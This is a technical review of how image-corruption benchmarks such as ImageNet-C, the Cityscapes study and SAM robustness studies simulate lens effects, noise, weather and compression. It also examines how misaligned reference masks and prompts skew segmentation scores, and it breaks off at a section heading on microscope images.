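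The usual shortcut ignores both differences and shifts whole colour channels sideways by a fixed number of pixels. The example below compares the methods on a row of pixels with a black-white edge between pixels 5 and 6. Each cell gives the red, green and blue values. In the second line, red has moved two pixels right and blue two pixels left. In the third, nothing has moved, but red and blue are averages over three pixels.

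| Pixel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Channels shifted | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 255 | 0, 0, 255 | 0, 255, 255 | 0, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |
| Red and blue out of focus | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 85, 0, 85 | 170, 255, 170 | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 |

At an edge between black and white, the shift produces two blue and two cyan pixels, and the difference in focus produces a dark purple pixel next to a pale green one. Neither method changes areas of even colour, so the damage is confined to edges, where a segmentation model has to draw its outlines.

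A fixed shift puts a blue fringe on the left side of every bright object and a red one on the right. A lens that magnifies red more than blue puts the red fringe on the side facing away from the centre of the picture, so the fringes swap sides between the left and right halves and disappear in the middle. A fixed shift is a reasonable model of one small patch, where the displacement hardly varies. *Fast Two-step Blind Optical Aberration Correction* (2022) applies fixed shifts of up to four pixels along each axis to small patches to make training examples for a program that removes fringes.

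Wang and colleagues list a shift of 15 pixels both horizontally and vertically for their chromatic aberration, or 21 pixels along the diagonal. A lens would have to magnify one colour almost 2 per cent more than the others to displace it that far in the corner of a Cityscapes frame, and it would displace the colour less everywhere else. The 15-pixel shift would split a post 10 pixels wide into separate coloured posts instead of giving it a fringe. This corruption therefore tests how SAM handles ghost images more than how it handles the fringes that cheap lenses produce.

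A closer approximation scales the channels. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) enlarges the green channel by a factor S and also lets each channel slide by its own amount:

x′ = S·x + tₓ and y′ = S·y + t_y

The paper attributes the scaling of colour channels to longitudinal aberration and the sliding to lateral aberration, whereas optics textbooks use "lateral" for a difference in magnification. Scaling the channels about the centre produces fringes that widen towards the edges of the image. It does not reproduce the difference in focus between colours, which needs a separate blur for each channel.

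Most cameras record only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics* notes that this step works poorly when the colours are misaligned, so real colour fringes contain further errors. *Fast Two-step* imitates this sequence by shifting the colour channels, adding noise, and then reducing the picture to one colour per pixel. A benchmark that shifts the channels afterwards, in a finished photograph, leaves out these errors.

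### Radial distortion

Radial distortion moves pixels towards or away from the centre without mixing them. Hugemann, in *Lens Correction*, gives the polynomial that ImageMagick and several photographic programs use:

R = (a·r³ + b·r² + c·r + d) · r

For each pixel at distance r from the centre of the new picture, the program looks up the colour at distance R from the centre of the old one. Distances are in units of half the picture's shorter side. The four coefficients normally add up to 1, which keeps points at r = 1 in place. Multiplying out the formula gives a fourth-degree polynomial in r, which is the form used in NIH software for medical images. Kamann and Rother used a polynomial of this degree for their barrel distortion.

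Hugemann lists a = 0.06335, b = −0.18432 and c = −0.13009 for correcting the wide-angle mode of a GoPro action camera. In a picture 1,024 pixels high, the correction assigns a pixel 768 pixels from the centre the colour found 657 pixels from the centre, so the lens had shifted that part of the scene inwards by 111 pixels. The shift at the same place is 19 pixels for the Nikon Coolpix 995, an ordinary compact camera, at its widest setting.

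Wang and colleagues list coefficients for another common formula:

r′ = r · (1 + k₁r² + k₂r⁴ + k₃r⁶)

The distortion coefficients are k₁ = −0.5, k₂ = 0.05 and k₃ = 0. They move a point at r = 1 to r = 0.55. The size of this shift in pixels depends on the unit of r, usually the focal length of the lens, so the same coefficients can produce mild or severe distortion.

Zoom blur and radial distortion both stretch a picture about its centre. In radial distortion, the stretching factor R/r changes with distance from the centre, and each new pixel takes its colour from one place in the old picture. A straight kerb becomes curved but stays sharp, and software can largely straighten it if the coefficients are known. Zoom blur averages many enlarged copies of the picture, each stretched by a uniform factor. Straight lines stay straight, but fine detail is permanently lost.

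Elastic transformation also moves pixels, but at random. It draws a random displacement for each pixel and smooths the displacements with a Gaussian, so that neighbouring pixels move together. ImageNet-C first tilts and stretches the whole picture by a random amount. This stretching is large at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 it is much smaller and the main distortion is a fine ripple, so the levels differ in the kind of distortion as well as its strength.

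### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each of a pixel's three colour values. In ImageNet-C, the standard deviation of these numbers rises from 20 at level 1 to 97 at level 5, on a colour scale from 0 to 255. The noise hides fine texture but largely preserves the average colour of a large area. ImageNet-C then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255, which shifts the averages of very dark and very bright areas. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) draws its noise uniformly from a fixed range, so it contains no rare extreme values.

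Shot noise imitates the counting of light particles. If x is a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1 and c is the average count for a fully bright pixel, the new value is a random count with average c·x, divided by c. c falls from 60 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. At level 5, a pixel at half brightness averages 1.5 particles in each colour and records none 22 per cent of the time. Speckle noise multiplies a random number by the pixel's brightness and adds the result to the pixel, so black pixels stay black.

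Impulse noise replaces values instead of adding to them. At level 1 it sets 3 per cent of all colour values to 0 or the maximum and leaves the rest unchanged. At level 5 it replaces 27 per cent. It treats the three colours separately, so at level 5 about 61 per cent of pixels have at least one false colour value. ImageMagick's guide recommends a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value in its neighbourhood, as the best remedy for this type of noise.

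The intensity-dependent model of Kamann and Rother combines luminance noise, which adds the same random number to all three colours and gives grey specks, with chrominance noise, which is drawn separately for each colour. For a value Φ between 0 and 1 and a strength w, the formula is:

I′ = log₂(2^Φ + w · (N_luminance + N_chrominance))

Without noise, the logarithm cancels the power and returns Φ. A small amount of noise changes a black pixel twice as much as a white one, because the logarithm is steeper for small numbers. Cameras similarly amplify noise in dark areas when they brighten shadows for display. The settings are also milder than those for Gaussian noise. At level 3 on Cityscapes, the average signal-to-noise ratio (higher is cleaner) is 14.4 for the intensity-dependent model and 6.8 for Gaussian noise. Any better score under the intensity-dependent noise is therefore partly due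 to that noise being weaker.

### Weather

ImageNet-C makes fog with the diamond-square algorithm. Starting from the corners of a square, the algorithm sets each midpoint to the average of the surrounding points plus a random amount. It then repeats this on ever smaller squares with ever smaller random amounts, until it has a cloudy pattern f with values from 0 to 1. The function adds the pattern to the picture x and scales the sum down:

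x′ = (x + c·f) · m / (m + c)

Here m is the brightest value in the picture, and c rises from 1.5 to 3. If m is 1, contrast falls to 40 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 5. Outlines become fainter but stay in place, and the clouds add pale patches with soft edges. The computed fog does not thicken with distance, so unlike real fog it does not hide a far-off car before a near one.

For snow, the function fills a grid with random numbers, enlarges it so that they form flakes, and deletes all but the highest values. A motion blur turns the flakes into falling streaks. The function then blends the picture with a paler, greyer version of itself and adds the streaks and an upside-down copy of them. Snow therefore reduces colour and contrast across the whole picture and adds many small bright shapes, which introduce new edges and cover parts of real outlines.

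The frost function adds a random crop from one of five pictures of ice to the test image. At level 1, the test image has a weight of 1 and the ice has a weight of 0.4. At level 5, the weights are 0.6 and 0.75, so the ice has more weight than the test image. The ice adds real texture and sharp crystal edges. Where the sum exceeds the maximum pixel value, the picture turns white and the scene disappears.

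### Compression, brightness and colour

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, and rounds the fine ones so heavily that many drop to zero. It usually rounds colour more heavily than brightness. Fine texture and faint edges vanish, false edges appear along block borders, and ripples appear beside strong outlines. ImageNet-C lowers the quality setting from 25 out of 100 at level 1 to 7 at level 5. Pixelation also makes blocks, by shrinking the picture and enlarging it again. At level 5 it shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width and height, which leaves one colour for every 16 pixels.

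The brightness function adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. At level 5, all pixels that were brighter than 0.5 reach the maximum, so the differences in brightness between them are lost. The contrast function moves every value towards the picture's average, and at level 5 only 5 per cent of the original differences remain. *Transferring Styles* reduces them to 1 per cent, which would shrink the full range from black to white to fewer than three of the usual 255 steps.

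Two of the extra corruptions, saturation and spatter, change in kind partway up the scale. Saturation removes most of the colour at levels 1 and 2 but exaggerates it from level 3. Spatter is translucent water up to level 3 and opaque brown mud at levels 4 and 5. Averaging either corruption over its five levels therefore combines two different tests, and a model that depends heavily on colour could do worse at level 2 of saturation than at level 3.

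The settings of Wang and colleagues show how far two suites can differ under the same names.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation out of 255 | 20, 31, 46, 66, 97 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, share of values replaced | 3, 6, 9, 17, 27% | 15% |
| JPEG quality | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 15 |
| Contrast, multiplied by | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 2 |
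| Saturation, multiplied by | 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5, 20 | 0.5 |

The study's Gaussian noise is slightly stronger than level 5 of ImageNet-C, while its JPEG compression equals level 3. Its ranking of Gaussian noise as more harmful to SAM than JPEG compression therefore compares extreme noise with moderate compression. A contrast factor of 2 would normally increase contrast, whereas ImageNet-C reduces it.

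## When the distortion moves the object: labels, prompts and reference masks

Scoring a model on a distorted image requires the correct mask for that image. Benchmark designers nearly always reuse the clean image's mask, which is safe only if the corruption leaves every object's outline where it was.

Additive noise changes pixel values without moving anything, so the original mask still fits the object, even when the noise is too strong for anyone to see the outline. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of aerial and satellite images, applies six corruptions that preserve the image's size and pixel alignment (Gaussian noise, motion blur, downsampling, fog, shadow and stripes) and reuses the original masks for all of them. But motion blur can change an object's outline even when the pixel grid stays aligned. The study's version averages pixels along a horizontal window, which turns a car 40 pixels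 long into a longer streak.

### Moving the mask with the picture

Radial distortion moves almost every pixel, so a mask copied from the clean picture ends up in the wrong place. In the lens examples above, the compact camera shifted part of the scene by 19 pixels and the GoPro by 111. If an object 60 pixels wide moves 19 pixels sideways without changing size, a model that outlines it perfectly will score an IoU of (60 − 19) / (60 + 19), or 52 per cent, against the copied mask. If the object moves 111 pixels, the same model will score zero.

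When a distortion moves objects, the remedy is to warp the reference mask in the same way as the picture, as Kamann and Rother did for barrel distortion. Image software normally blends neighbouring pixels when it warps a picture, but for a mask it has to copy the label of the nearest pixel, because blended class numbers are meaningless. In the numbering that Cityscapes models usually train on, a person is 11, a rider 12 and a car 13, so averaging a person and a car would give a rider.

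*SAM Meets Robotic Surgery* (2023), which tests SAM on surgical instruments, avoids the problem by leaving out elastic transformation so that images and masks stay consistent.

Wang and colleagues include both radial distortion and elastic transformation but do not state whether they warped the masks. For elastic transformation, this probably matters little. The usual recipe smooths random numbers between −1 and 1 with a Gaussian of width σ and multiplies them by a strength α. With the study's values of σ = 10 and α = 100, a typical pixel would move 1.6 pixels along each axis. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) uses values up to α = 150 with σ = 4, which by the same recipe gives about 6 pixels, enough to matter for thin objects.

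The answer could matter a great deal for radial distortion, but it cannot be determined from the scores of Wang and colleagues. Under radial distortion, SAM's recall fell by 1.8 per cent and its precision by 13.5 per cent. Objects that had grown beyond their original masks would produce this pattern, but snow, which does not move objects, produced a similar one, with recall rising by 2.8 per cent and precision falling by 12.3 per cent.

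### Uneven glass and heated air

Warping the mask along with the image lets us measure how much a change of shape harms a model, without counting the error from misplaced labels. Knauthe, Rak and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transparency Distortion Robustness for SOTA Image Segmentation Tasks* for the wavy distortions seen behind old window panes or above hot ground. They applied the same distortion to each image in the ADE20K validation set and to its mask.

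The researchers compared two kinds of distortion. The global version distorts the whole picture as a single lens would. The grid version divides the picture into 10 by 10 patches and gives each patch its own random radial distortion. Strips 10 pixels wide between the patches blend one distortion into the next, so unbroken lines stay unbroken. A setting σ limits the random coefficients and is proportional to the average distance pixels move. The researchers chose its range by eye, stopping at 0.4 for the global version, where too much of the picture fell outside the frame, and at 0.5 for the grid, beyond which outlines often broke apart.

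The models were trained only on clean images. Three were versions of Swin Transformer, a widely used segmentation network. One had 60 million parameters. The other two had 121 million each, and one of these was pretrained on a larger set of photographs. The remaining models used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model pretrained on a far larger collection.

Every model lost mIoU under both distortions. The paper shows these losses only as curves. The grid did more damage than the global bend, even though the same coefficients probably move pixels much less far in a patch a tenth as wide as the picture. Small local ripples apparently harm a segmentation model more than a large smooth bend. The extra photographs helped Swin against the grid but made no clear difference under the global distortion. DINOv2 lost much less than any Swin model under the grid.

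Knauthe and colleagues also counted the classes each model found per picture, to learn whether the models were misplacing boundaries or misidentifying objects. The reference masks contain 9.45 classes on average. The small Swin's count rose from 10.97 with no distortion to 11.81 with the strongest grid, while the larger one's fell from 10.35 to 10.17. The team took these small changes as a sign that the models still identified the right classes and mainly had trouble with boundaries. The count is weak evidence for that, because a model that mistakes a truck for a car may still find the same number of classes. One of the paper's examples shows this error. Others show objects that are missing, misshapen, or correctly outlined but split between several classes.

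Training on distorted pictures barely helped. Knauthe and colleagues retrained the larger Swin from scratch and also fine-tuned the finished model, but only fine-tuning on distorted pictures improved the score on them, and only slightly. A different pretraining method raised the small Swin's score on clean pictures but not on distorted ones. They suggest that a network may need to see objects in their original shape to learn the task. DINOv2's results are evidence against a strong version of this idea, since the distorted pictures evidently still contained enough information for a model with better pretraining. Real glass also adds reflections and lowers contrast, which the simulation leaves out, so it would be a harder test in that respect.

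### Smears and split colours

Zoom blur has no comparable remedy, because each object occupies many positions at once. If a picture grows steadily to 1.2 times its original size, the largest factor at level 3 of ImageNet-C, a point 500 pixels from the centre leaves a 100-pixel streak that ends 600 pixels from the centre.

Now take a square object, 100 pixels on each side, whose middle lies 500 pixels to the right of the centre. As the picture grows, the square's left edge travels from 450 to 540 pixels and its right edge from 550 to 660, while its height increases from 100 to 120. The smear covers 9,900 pixels between 450 and 540 and another 14,400 in the square's final position, or 24,300 in all. The clean mask covers 10,000 of these. A perfect segmenter of the visible smear would therefore score:

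IoU = 10,000 / 24,300 = 41%

That segmenter would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 41 per cent. Other equally defensible masks score even lower.

| What the model marks | Pixels marked | Overlap with clean mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel the square crosses | 24,300 | 10,000 | 41% |
| The square's position halfway through, at factor 1.1 | 12,100 | 5,500 | 33% |
| Only pixels the square covers throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

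To score 100 per cent, a model would have to mark where the square was before the enlargement began. But zooming in and zooming out at a steady rate leave the same smear, so the picture does not show which end of the smear came first.

The loss also depends on the object's position and size. A perfect outline of the smear would score 69 per cent if the same square were in the middle of the picture, and 25 per cent for a square of 40 by 40 pixels, 500 pixels from the centre. A low score under zoom blur therefore partly reflects the layout of the test pictures.

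Shifting the colour channels creates a different ambiguity, because each channel can have its own outline. If the red channel of a white 100-pixel square moves 15 pixels right and 15 down, a mask that follows the red outline has an IoU of 57 per cent with the clean mask. A mask of the area inside any of the outlines scores 78 per cent, and one that follows green or blue scores 100. If a lens shifts red only two pixels sideways, a mask that follows the red outline still scores 96 per cent. The clean mask is therefore a fair reference for ordinary colour fringes but a doubtful one for the 15-pixel shift that Wang and colleagues used.

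In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) criticise the off-centre motion blur in ImageNet-C and COCO-C because it shifts objects away from their labels. Their first correction shifts the blur kernel so that its weighted centre lies at the origin, which keeps the object's average position the same. The second enlarges each box by the kernel's farthest reach in every direction to contain the whole smear.

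Under the most severe blur, detectors trained on pictures blurred with off-centre kernels scored up to 8 to 10 points lower in average precision than those trained with centred kernels. The difference was smaller on datasets with real or more realistic blur. On RealBlur, a set of photographs taken with paired cameras, the detector trained with centred kernels scored 35.6 and the one trained without centring scored 34.5.

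Enlarged boxes are hard to apply to semantic segmentation. Boxes may overlap, but a pixel can have only one class, and the enlarged masks of a pedestrian and the road behind would share some pixels. A benchmark could assign each pixel to the object that supplied most of its colour, but another team could reasonably choose a different convention.

### Clicks and boxes from the clean picture

Promptable models need a click or a box for each test object, and evaluators usually derive these from the mask too. Wang and colleagues examined each human mask and chose the points or boxes that best captured the object. Such a click still lands on the object in a noisy copy of the image, but it may miss after radial distortion. If a 60-pixel object moves 111 pixels, a click on its old center lands on something else. SAM then follows the prompt, outlines the wrong thing and scores zero.

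When a distortion moves the object, warping the click along with the image keeps it on the same point of the object. For a box, the evaluator should warp the mask first and draw a new box around the result, because a box drawn from the old box's warped corners may not enclose the whole object.

Under zoom blur, a click placed using the clean picture can land on a mixture of object and background. In the worked example, the pixel at the large square's original centre gets 56 per cent of its colour from the square. For the 40-pixel square the share is only 21 per cent, so the click falls mostly on background. A box from the clean picture can instead raise the score, because it marks where the object was before the blur, which someone looking at the blurred picture could not know. A user would supply neither prompt, because a user clicks on the object where it appears in the distorted picture.

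### The model's own mask as the reference

In *Robustness of SAM*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 100 random images from SA-1B, SAM's training set, and applied the 15 common corruptions from ImageNet-C at all five levels. They ran SAM in its "everything" mode, which is meant to segment all objects in a picture without human prompts. They compared its output on each corrupted copy with its output on the clean original rather than with human masks.

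This method needs no annotators, and these images had no independent reference anyway, because SAM had generated the masks published with SA-1B. But the method measures stability rather than correctness. SAM scores 100 per cent if it outlines a shirt instead of the person wearing it on both copies, and loses points if it corrects that mistake on the corrupted copy.

Stability does set limits on correctness, though they are wide. Let a be the IoU between the clean output and the true mask, and b the IoU between the clean and corrupted outputs. The quantity 1 − IoU behaves like a distance, so the triangle inequality applies. If the object has not moved, then:

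a + b − 1 ≤ IoU(true mask, corrupted output) ≤ 1 − |a − b|

With a = 80 per cent and b = 75 per cent, the corrupted output's true IoU could be anywhere from 55 to 95 per cent, so the same stability score could accompany a loss of 25 points or a gain of 15.

The paper also leaves unclear how it scored "everything" mode, which returns many masks per picture. It defines the score for a single map that marks each pixel as masked or not, and gives no rule for pairing the masks or combining them into that map. If the team merged them, a misplaced border between two neighbouring objects would not affect the score, because the pixels on both sides would count as masked.

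Sayed and Brostow had no labels for real blurred pictures, so they ran DetectoRS, a stronger detector, on the sharp version of each picture and used its boxes as the reference. This keeps the tested model's own errors out of the reference but introduces those of DetectoRS.

A reference mask drawn on the clean image also stays in place when a corruption moves the object, whether a person or a model drew it. Qiao and colleagues found that SAM was least stable under zoom blur and attributed this to the severe visual distortion. *On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) likewise reports that SAM is generally robust except to blur. The worked example suggests that part of SAM's instability under zoom blur comes from the shift in the object's outline.

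The scores for elastic transformation support the same conclusion. In the ImageNet-C code, the random stretching moves its anchor points by up to about a tenth of the picture's width at level 1, a fifth at level 2 and a fiftieth from level 3 onwards. SAM's stability was 62 per cent at level 1, 52 at level 2 and 81 at level 3, so it was lowest where the picture moved most. Warping SAM's mask of the clean picture in the same way, before comparing it with the mask of the distorted picture, would show how much of that loss came from displacement alone.

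## Which distortions hurt models trained on fixed classes

Results for networks with a fixed list of classes are simpler to interpret than those for Segment Anything, because these networks need no click or box and researchers nearly always score them against human masks. The results still depend on the severity settings and the metric. Kamann and Rother's 2019 Cityscapes study is the natural baseline because they tested 12 networks on the same 19 corruptions.

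### The Cityscapes baseline

The table gives some of the results for two networks, as mIoU in per cent averaged over severity levels. Xception-71 is the strongest DeepLabv3+ network on clean images, and GSCNN has the highest score on them of all 12 networks.

| Corruption | Xception-71 | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| PSF blur | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Geometric (barrel) distortion | 71.0 | 42.7 |
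| Motion blur | 64.1 | 58.9 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 58.4 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 12.0 |
| Frost | 20.2 | 32.6 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 5.5 |
| Impulse noise | 10.8 | 2.6 |

Xception-71's score drops by less than 8 points under each of the two lens effects and by 15 to 18 points under motion and defocus blur. JPEG compression halves the score, and frost, snow and the two kinds of noise reduce it by about three quarters or more. The noise averages leave out the two strongest levels.

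PSF blur is the mildest corruption for all 12 networks. Snow causes the lowest score for five networks, impulse noise for four and Gaussian noise for three. Those three corruptions and shot noise are among the five worst for every network.

The middle of the ranking is much less stable. PSPNet, an older network, scores 78.8 on clean images, almost the same as Xception-71, but it scores 21.4 under JPEG compression, compared with 40.2 for Xception-71, and 34.4 in fog, compared with 64.1. The group names are also a poor guide to how much damage a distortion does. "Weather" includes both fog and snow, which are 45 points apart for Xception-71, and "noise" ranges from 10.8 for impulse noise to 50.2 for the intensity-dependent model, partly because the intensity-dependent noise is weaker.

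GSCNN is an example of how poorly a clean score can predict a model's worst result. It has the highest score of the 12 models under six corruptions, including fog, frost and brightness, and the lowest under Gaussian noise, impulse noise and JPEG compression. An mIoU of 2.6 means that the segmentation has almost completely failed. If road filled 40 per cent of all pixels, a program that labelled every pixel "road" would score 40 for that class and zero for the other 18, or 2.1 on average.

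Under barrel distortion, the six DeepLabv3+ networks lose between 5 and 8 points, while the six others lose between 30 and 38. This gap is hard to explain, because the six others have little in common and their clean scores range from 65.9 to 80.9. Since their losses are still so similar, the gap might come from a difference in training or scoring rather than design. Scoring distorted images against unwarped masks would produce losses of this kind, but Kamann and Rother warped their masks.

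The modest effect of blur is probably due in part to the large size of Cityscapes images, on which a given blur radius is milder. Defocus blur with radii from 3 to 10 pixels lowers Xception-71's score by only 18 points on average, whereas Vasiljevic and colleagues measured a 47-point drop at eight pixels on the much smaller images of PASCAL VOC. The networks also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that blur may rank differently among distortions on other images.

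### Small and distant objects

PSF blur lowers the mIoU of most networks by only about two points, but Kamann and Rother found that the additional errors fall especially on distant objects. The networks miss people far down the road or misclassify them as a similar class, such as "rider". This happens even though distant objects tend to appear near the middle of a driving scene, where the simulated lens blurs least.

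Errors on small objects barely change mIoU because large objects contribute most of the pixels. If a frame contains one pedestrian of 30,000 pixels near the car and another of 200 pixels in the distance, a network that outlines the near one perfectly and misses the other still gets an IoU of 99.3 per cent for "person". Object detection on COCO has separate scores for small, medium and large objects. With similar scores for semantic segmentation, PSF blur might well rank as more damaging.

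The number of small objects in a dataset also affects how much a network's design matters under blur. DeepLabv3+ uses atrous convolutions, filters that skip pixels to cover a wider area. Without them, the network often fails to detect classes that fill only small regions of a Cityscapes frame, and its score under defocus blur with the Xception-71 backbone drops from 60.9 to 57.9. On PASCAL VOC, where scenes with small objects are rare, atrous convolutions did not protect against blur.

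### SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage

All 12 networks in the baseline are convolutional and date from 2019 or earlier. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim group behind the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, covers newer designs. Its segmentation part applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3 to 76 models trained on Cityscapes, ADE20K or PASCAL VOC, including versions of SegFormer, Mask2Former and InternImage. SegFormer and many versions of Mask2Former use a transformer backbone, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of an image.

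Scores on clean images have risen over the years, but scores on corrupted images have not kept pace. The benchmark measures robustness by GAM₃, a model's lowest mIoU over the 15 corruptions. Models with transformer backbones score significantly higher than convolutional ones. InternImage scores highest, but still far below its own score on clean images. Its result complicates the case for transformers because the paper counts it as one, although it is built from deformable convolutions, filters that adjust which pixels they sample.

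Agnihotri and colleagues found that models with more parameters tended to score higher under most corruptions on Cityscapes and ADE20K, though the correlation on Cityscapes was weak. They had too few models on PASCAL VOC to draw a firm conclusion.

It is harder to say whether noise and snow are still the worst distortions for these models. GAM₃ does not show which corruption produced the lowest score. Agnihotri and colleagues use scatter plots to compare scores under one corruption with those under another, but the plots give no numerical values and the accompanying text does not rank the corruptions. Neither summary shows how far the gap between noise and blur has shrunk since 2019.

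If a newer model has a higher GAM₃ than an older one, its lowest score is above the older model's lowest score, so it must do better on whichever corruption was worst for the older model. That corruption may still be the newer model's worst, or a different one may have replaced it.

The Mannheim group has released all its evaluations with the code, so anyone could calculate the ranking. The fairest way to measure progress would be to compare old and new models within the benchmark, for example PSPNet and SegFormer, both at severity 3. Subtracting the scores in Kamann and Rother from the new ones would be misleading, because the older scores are averages over several severity levels.

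### Camouflaged objects

Papers from more specialised fields do print scores for each corruption, though mostly for older designs. They often use the Dice coefficient instead of IoU:

Dice = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The Dice score counts the overlap twice, so it is never lower than IoU for the same mask. In the first worked example, the blurred mask has an IoU of 69.0 per cent and a Dice score of 81.7 per cent.

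*COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applied eight corruptions at five severity levels to 2,026 pictures of objects that blend into their surroundings, such as insects on bark, and tested three published networks on them without retraining. The table gives each network's Dice scores in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Corruption | SINet-v2 | ZoomNet | PFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 73.4 | 69.9 | 68.1 |
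| Brightness | 73.1 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Fog | 73.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 72.9 | 66.1 | 64.6 |
| JPEG compression | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Rain | 63.2 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 58.0 | 50.8 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 56.6 | 53.1 | 47.7 |
| Motion blur | 54.9 | 52.3 | 53.0 |

Motion blur does the most damage to SINet-v2, Gaussian blur to ZoomNet and Gaussian noise to PFNet. Sayem's abstract names the two blurs as the most harmful, but noise does more damage than Gaussian blur to both PFNet and SINet-v2. Averaged over the three networks, scores under these three corruptions are within about one point of each other.

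On Cityscapes, by contrast, noise did far more damage than blur. Differences in corruption strength do not obviously explain this, because Sayem's strongest Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 40) and strongest Gaussian blur (a radius of 2.5 pixels) both fall between levels 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C. The difference in images is a better explanation. A camouflaged animal differs from its background mainly in fine texture and faint edges, which blur removes, whereas a car usually also differs from the road in colour and shape.

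The good results in fog are weaker evidence of robustness because Sayem's fog is mild. It mixes in at most 44 per cent white, which leaves at least 56 per cent of the original contrast, whereas even ImageNet-C's mildest fog can leave less. His JPEG compression is also mild, since its strongest setting, a quality of 20, lies between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C.

Averages over the five levels hide how steeply some scores fall. Under motion blur, SINet-v2 falls to 43.9 at level 5, where the blur is 11 pixels long. The paper also introduces a fourth network whose scores drop much less than the others', but Sayem trained it on the same eight types of corruption, so its scores do not measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

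### Video frames

Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, tested a DeepLabv3+ network with a MobileNet backbone on VIPER, which consists of labelled driving videos from a computer game. Two of their corruptions are specific to faulty video. "Frame drop" turns each frame black with 10 per cent probability, and "patch drop" does the same to each block of 8 by 8 pixels. They measured mIoU, pixel accuracy (the share of pixels classified correctly) and flicker (the share of pixels whose predicted class changes from one frame to the next). All figures are in per cent.

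| Corruption | mIoU | Pixel accuracy | Flicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 40.6 | 90.0 | 7.9 |
| Elastic transformation | 37.7 | 88.8 | 9.0 |
| Frame drop | 36.9 | 82.9 | 20.9 |
| JPEG compression | 10.9 | 31.3 | 21.6 |
| Patch drop | 6.0 | 16.4 | 45.4 |
| Impulse noise | 5.1 | 30.0 | 31.2 |

Frame drop and patch drop each remove about a tenth of all pixels. Frame drop removes whole frames and lowers mIoU by a tenth, roughly what one would expect if the network failed on the black frames and worked normally on the rest. Patch drop scatters the missing pixels over every frame and lowers mIoU by 85 per cent. The number of missing pixels is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends heavily on how they are arranged.

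The ranking also depends on the metric. Impulse noise is worst by mIoU, but patch drop is clearly worse by pixel accuracy and flicker. Frame drop barely lowers mIoU, yet it makes the output flicker more than two and a half times as much as on clean video. That flicker could matter for a car's braking system even if the average mask is good.

Impulse noise did more damage than JPEG compression in the VIPER test, as it did in the results of Kamann and Rother, whose DeepLabv3+ network with a MobileNet backbone scored 7.0 under impulse noise and 27.2 under JPEG compression. The VIPER test used a JPEG quality of 10, equal to level 4 of ImageNet-C, and replaced about 10 per cent of colour values with noise, slightly more than level 3. It did not include blur or snow, so it can't be used to rank them on these videos.

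Dutson and colleagues then added small modules that let the network use earlier frames, and trained them separately for each corruption. The mIoU rose to 40.5 under patch drop and 39.9 under impulse noise, but only to 33.7 under JPEG compression, which became the most damaging of the five corruptions. This is probably because noise and missing patches affect different pixels in each frame, so earlier frames still contain what the current one lacks, while compression removes fine detail from every frame.

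### Brain scans

Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, tested two small networks on simulated magnetic resonance scans of brain tumours, generated from a computer model of 60 heads. One was U-Net, the standard design for medical images, and the other was Attention U-Net, which adds a mechanism for suppressing irrelevant regions. Both scored about 99 per cent Dice on clean slices, which they would be unlikely to do on real scans.

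At severity 3, six of the eight corruptions did little or moderate harm. U-Net scored 98.5 under JPEG compression, 96.2 under motion blur, 95.8 under defocus blur and 89.8 under random black patches. Its score fell to 39.3 under a change of contrast and to 32.3 under Gaussian noise. Attention U-Net did worse under the contrast change (24.1) than under noise (48.6). The paper's text ranks the contrast change as worst for both networks, but its table shows that noise was worse for U-Net.

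The "contrast" corruption here raises each brightness value to a power below 1, which lightens dark tissue more than bright tissue. This again differs from the contrast operation in ImageNet-C. A car in a photograph is still recognisable when it looks paler, but the relative brightness of tissues in these scans is one of the main signs of a tumour.

Noise did little damage until level 3. Attention U-Net scored 98.6 at level 2, but 48.6 at level 3 and 8.9 at level 5. A benchmark that stopped at level 2 would have missed this drop.

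A second experiment casts some doubt on where noise ranks among the distortions. The team ran Attention U-Net 30 times per slice, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averaged the predictions. Under the same level 3 noise, Dice rose from 48.6 to 91.1, which the paper attributes to the averaging. But the higher score comes from 120 slices that all contain tumours, while the lower one comes from the full set of 400, many of which contain none. On a slice without a tumour, the usual Dice formula gives zero if even one pixel is wrongly marked, so false alarms on these slices could explain part of the difference. Under the contrast change, Dice was still only 20.5 in the second experiment.

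### Cells under a microscope

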